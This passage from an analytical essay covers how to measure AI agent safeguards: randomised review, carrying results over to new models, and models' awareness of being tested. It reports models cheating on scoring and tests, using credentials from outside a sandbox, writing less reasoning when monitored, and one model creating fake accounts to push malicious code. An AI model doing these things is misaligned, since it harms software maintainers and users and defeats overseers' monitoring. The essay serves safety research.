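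The same formula shows that intervening can increase total harm when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of sessions would end in harm, and intervening in every session would prevent 90% of that harm. Total harm would still rise if the intervention caused harm in more than 0.91% of the sessions that would have been safe. An approval prompt is unlikely to cause that much harm, but undoing an action halfway through a database migration might. An intervention that lowers task success can still improve safety, because stopping an agent keeps it from finishing its task but may also keep it from doing damage.

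### The cost of withholding review

Randomising review means some risky actions run without it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unreviewed actions causes harm, and review would halve that rate. An experiment with equal groups needs about 94,000 actions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 seconds per review, reviewing half of them would take human reviewers about 390 hours. The other half would cause about 23 harms that review would have prevented.

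The experiment would allow about 23 avoidable harms however rare the harm is, because if harm were ten times as common, the experiment would need only a tenth as many actions. Whether the experiment is ethical therefore depends on how bad each harm would be and on what the company already does. Most people would accept 23 badly edited files to learn whether a safeguard works, but not 23 deleted customer databases. If the company currently reviews nothing, the same experiment prevents about 23 harms.

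Reviewing a larger share of actions has a limited benefit because the company then needs more actions in total. The method works with any known probability of review strictly between 0 and 1, so the company could review 95% of actions and leave out a random 5%. It would then need about 640,000 actions, nearly seven times as many, and would still allow about 16 avoidable harms.

A better approach is for the company to review every irreversible action and randomise review only for low-risk actions or those where its staff disagree about whether review is worthwhile. The estimate would apply only to the randomised actions. Review might help far more with a production database than with a scratch file, and an experiment on scratch files couldn't measure that difference.

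Companies can also add review to a random half of the actions that a product already lets run unchecked, which reduces no one's protection. They can send each risky action to one of two reviewers at random, which compares the reviewers without leaving any of these actions unchecked. Or they can make the dangerous action impossible to carry out, as in Anthropic's study with paid testers, but then they measure what reviewers catch and have to infer how much harm that prevents.

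### From simulated customers to real users

A language model played the customers in Sawarni and colleagues' shop, and each run's result was available as soon as the run ended. In a real deployment, harm is seldom known that soon. The reviewer was also a model and examined each proposal afresh, so the results don't show what a tired person would do after the fiftieth prompt.

Human reviewers also make it harder to assume that one run doesn't affect another. If one person covers ten sessions, each extra review in one session leaves less attention for the other nine. The experiment would then compare reviewed actions with unreviewed ones even though the reviews had made other sessions less safe. Users might also change their behaviour. Someone who knows that a reviewer checks half of the agent's commands may stop reading them, and would then be less protected when a command was randomly assigned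 no review.

Randomising in live use is feasible on a large scale. Arena ranks AI models by how they perform for its users, and it draws the main model at random for each agent session. It had 128,244 sessions in one week. But it randomises once per session and compares models, so its data can't show whether stepping in partway through would have helped. Its outcomes include users' approval, their complaints, and how quickly an agent recovers from a failed command. To study whether stepping in prevents harm, a company would have to randomise at individual steps and track what happened to people's files and systems after the session ended.

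## Do findings from one model's logs hold for the next model or setting?

A company could measure a safeguard's effect without bias and still be wrong about what the safeguard will do next year, because the model, the work and the users will have changed. Randomisation makes the estimate unbiased only for the sessions in the experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the transfer of an experimental result to a new population "transportability" and work out which assumptions permit it.

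### When only the mix of tasks changes

In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well at each age in both cities, the researchers can average the age-specific results over New York's ages:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here z is age, and the asterisk marks the new population.

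The same formula works for the earlier approval example. Suppose a flawless experiment had found that in production, the harm rate was 5.0% with manual approval and 8.0% with automatic approval, while in the sandbox it was 0.5% with manual approval and 1.0% with automatic approval. The company then gains two customers whose work is different.

| Share of sessions in production | Manual | Automatic | Difference (points) |
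|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (original users) | 2.75% | 4.5% | 1.75 |
| 10% (first customer) | 0.95% | 1.7% | 0.75 |
| 90% (second customer) | 4.55% | 7.3% | 2.75 |

Manual approval prevents nearly four times as much harm per session for the second customer as for the first, although it works equally well for both customers within each type of task.

A harm rate carries over to a new model or setting only if the rate within each type of task stays the same. This is a stricter requirement than the one for a safeguard's effect, where only the difference the safeguard makes within each type must stay the same. Whether the effect carries over also depends on how it is measured. If a new model halves every harm rate, the difference in production between automatic and manual approval falls from 3 percentage points to 1.5, but automatic approval still has 1.6 times the harm rate of manual approval.

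To apply a finding to another model or setting, an analyst has to account for more than confounders. According to *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016), a diagram for this purpose must include every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs between the populations. Some of these causes may not have influenced who got the safeguard, so results from a randomised experiment need correcting for these differences as much as results from a log do.

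Reweighting by a proxy can give the wrong answer. Suppose the log records directory names but not task type, and the names indicate the right type 80% of the time. Half of the original users' sessions have production-like names, compared with 32% of a new customer's. If the customer does the same work but names its directories differently, the effect is still 1.75 points. If it names them the same way but does less production work, 20% of its sessions are in production and the effect is 1.0 points. Reweighting by directory name gives about 1.5 in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills as a proxy for age, and conclude that the analyst has to know why the populations differ.

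### Actions the old model never took

Reweighting also requires every kind of session in the new setting to appear in the old data. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) lists this condition as transport-positivity, which is similar to overlap. The condition fails if a new model does something the old one never did.

Suppose an old agent never opened accounts on outside websites, and 1% of its sessions ended in harm. A new agent opens accounts in 10% of its sessions and otherwise behaves like the old one. Its harm rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × h, where h is the rate in sessions where it opens an account. The old log contains no information about h, so the new agent's rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%.

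The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. An analyst could not have estimated this risk by reweighting logs from agents that had never opened an account. Broad categories can hide the fact that an action is missing from the older logs. If the logs label both reading a page and opening an account as "web request", the old agent will seem to have done everything the new one does.

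### New models, new tools and new habits

Pearl and Bareinboim represent such changes with selection diagrams. The analyst draws the causal graph and adds an extra arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. By leaving an arrow out, the analyst assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both. Reweighting can correct for a difference in the mix of tasks. If the difference is in how the agent chooses its actions or in what those actions cause, the company usually needs new data.

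Changing the model changes the agent's actions, sometimes greatly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran leading models through the same 25 scenarios to see how often they gamed the scoring. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both models had the same tasks, so reweighting them could not turn one figure into the other.

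A safeguard's effect can differ between models too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, running each combination once for a total of 1,518 runs. Instructions not to cheat cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given them. The overall fall is well supported because it is based on 506 runs per prompt, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so the four increases could be chance. The instructions also changed how models cheated. They searched the web less and probed the test infrastructure more, so a detector that looked only for web searches would have overstated the benefit.

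Even the same model can have different harm rates in different products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Fable's logs would be a poor guide to harm from Mythos, because the users and their requests differ and Fable's safeguards block more requests.

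New tools and permissions change what an action does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the four break-ins that the company found in its cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same commands would have harmed nobody in a properly isolated simulation. A sandbox log that records no harm can therefore show, at best, which actions an agent takes. Someone still has to work out what those actions would do on a live system. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

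Users may change their habits once they have a safeguard. Suppose half of all users read each command and stop every dangerous one, while the other half read nothing. The company adds an automatic checker that stops 40% of dangerous commands. A two-week experiment finds that users and the checker together stop 70% of dangerous commands (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40%), up from 50%. Some months later, users have come to rely on the checker and only 10% still read the commands. Users and the checker now stop 46% (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 40%), which is less than users stopped on their own before the checker was added.

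In this example the safeguard itself changes whether the user reads the commands (the variable z). Pearl and Bareinboim show that the weights must then come from treated people in the new population. If the company sampled current sessions and found that 10% of users read the commands, it could update the old result to 46% without a new experiment. This works only if the remaining readers spot danger as well as the earlier ones did and the checker is as good as before.

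The agent may react to a safeguard as well. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Suppose a company tests a monitor on old logs, and it catches 80% of harmful sessions by reading the agent's reasoning. If the company then tells the agent about the monitor, the agent may write less reasoning, and the monitor will probably catch less than 80%.

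### The agent's belief as an unrecorded cause

An agent might also behave differently if it believes it is in a test, where "believes" is shorthand for whatever in the model's processing separates tests from real use. Logs have no field for this belief. Like other influences on the agent's choice of action, it is an unrecorded cause if the log omits part of the model's input or reasoning. Even with a complete log, the belief can make results differ between settings, because tests contain cues that ordinary work lacks.

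Write s for the share of sessions in which the agent suspects a test, h₁ for the harm rate in those sessions, and h₀ for the rate in the others:

harm rate = s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₀

If s is high in tests and low in real use, the tests mostly measure h₁ while users mostly face h₀.

Models often suspect during a test that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's testing of models before release. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true or acting on it.

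Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because linking a belief to a choice doesn't show that the model would have chosen differently without the belief.

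We also couldn't learn this by comparing runs where the model suspected a test with runs where it didn't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, most often in scenarios such as resistance to being shut down. These scenarios differ from ordinary tasks in many other ways, so the task would confound the comparison.

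### What the sandbox results can bear

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2's outputs also mentioned a suspected test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

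Suspicion of being tested could explain all of the improvement or only a small part of it, depending on how often Mythos 5.2 was suspicious. Suppose that it left the sandbox only when it did not suspect a test. If it was suspicious in 96% of runs, as in AISI's test, all the violations happened in the other 4%, and the rate in those runs was 3.1% / 0.04, or about 78%. That is twice Mythos 5's overall rate, so the new model might be no safer. If the 43% from Anthropic's audit is the better measure, the rate without suspicion was at most 3.1% / 0.57, or about 5%, and most of the improvement is real. Neither calculation is conclusive, because both shares come from other tests, but the difference shows how much the result depends on what counts as suspicion. Opus 5.5 did about as well in the sandbox with a lower awareness score, which is somewhat reassuring.

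XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, which both studied the fake-accounts incident, disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or awareness of the evaluation.

### Experiments that change the belief

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which ran models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but lowered Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

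This is good evidence that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can change its behaviour a lot, at least in that environment, but it doesn't establish the rate in real use. The model may have suspected a test even without the line, in which case 34% is already a mixture of h₁ and h₀. The line could also work as a hint to behave well, whether or not it changes what the model believes. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. But in a small check that points the same way, Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, although it had cheated far less than Opus 5.5 across a set of environments built to catch cheating.

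Researchers can also alter a model's internal state. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models and found an internal signal in each that separated test prompts from real conversations better than chance. The signal correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with written signs that the model was aware of being tested, which were absent from at least 93.9% of each model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the signal in four of the models, these written signs generally became more common.

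An analyst who searches a log for phrases such as "this may be a test" may therefore miss much of a model's awareness of being tested. The signal may also be a poor measure of that awareness. Benchmark questions differ from real chats in topic and style, and for most of the models the signal predicted the written signs no better than a random direction did. The experiment also measured what models wrote about tests, not whether they did anything harmful.

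Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect of awareness on conduct. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports some decline in measures of alignment when the company suppressed the model's internal signal of awareness, which suggests that awareness had been improving the results. But strong interference with a model's internal state can damage its performance generally, as Heidari and colleagues saw when one of their models began returning empty answers. Suppressing an unrelated signal of the same strength would help to separate the two explanations.

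Why a model is aware of being tested also matters. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) strengthened features linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in the model GPT-OSS-20b. This raised the model's awareness of tests about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming did. So a model that notices tests isn't necessarily hiding bad intentions, and it might even misbehave in a test because it infers that the researchers expect it to.

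An agent that believes it is being tested may be more careful because it thinks someone is watching, or less careful because it thinks nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the fake-accounts incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Belief that the targets were fake can't explain those attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

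### When a test still represents real use

Test results can still be useful when suspicion is high. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. An odd request that makes an agent suspect a test would do the same in real use, so a test with the same mix of tasks as real use still gives a fair picture. Fake-looking files or implausible tool replies are a bigger problem, because real users' sessions don't contain them.

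To measure the second kind, the investigators took tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code and ran them again in a simulated environment. They then asked models which of two transcripts came from an evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance, so the environment was fairly realistic. But all the models could identify the tests that mattered most, in which an agent had a chance to sabotage safety research. The study found no sabotage in any of the four models, but the investigators acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody would catch it.

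Replaying stored conversations also keeps the tasks realistic, within the limits described earlier. To measure how awareness of monitoring affects an agent, a company could monitor every session as usual and tell the agent about the monitoring in a random half of them. Comparing harm in the two halves would show how the notice affects harm, without leaving any session unprotected. It would not give the rate of harm in unmonitored sessions, because an agent may assume that someone is watching even if nobody has mentioned it.
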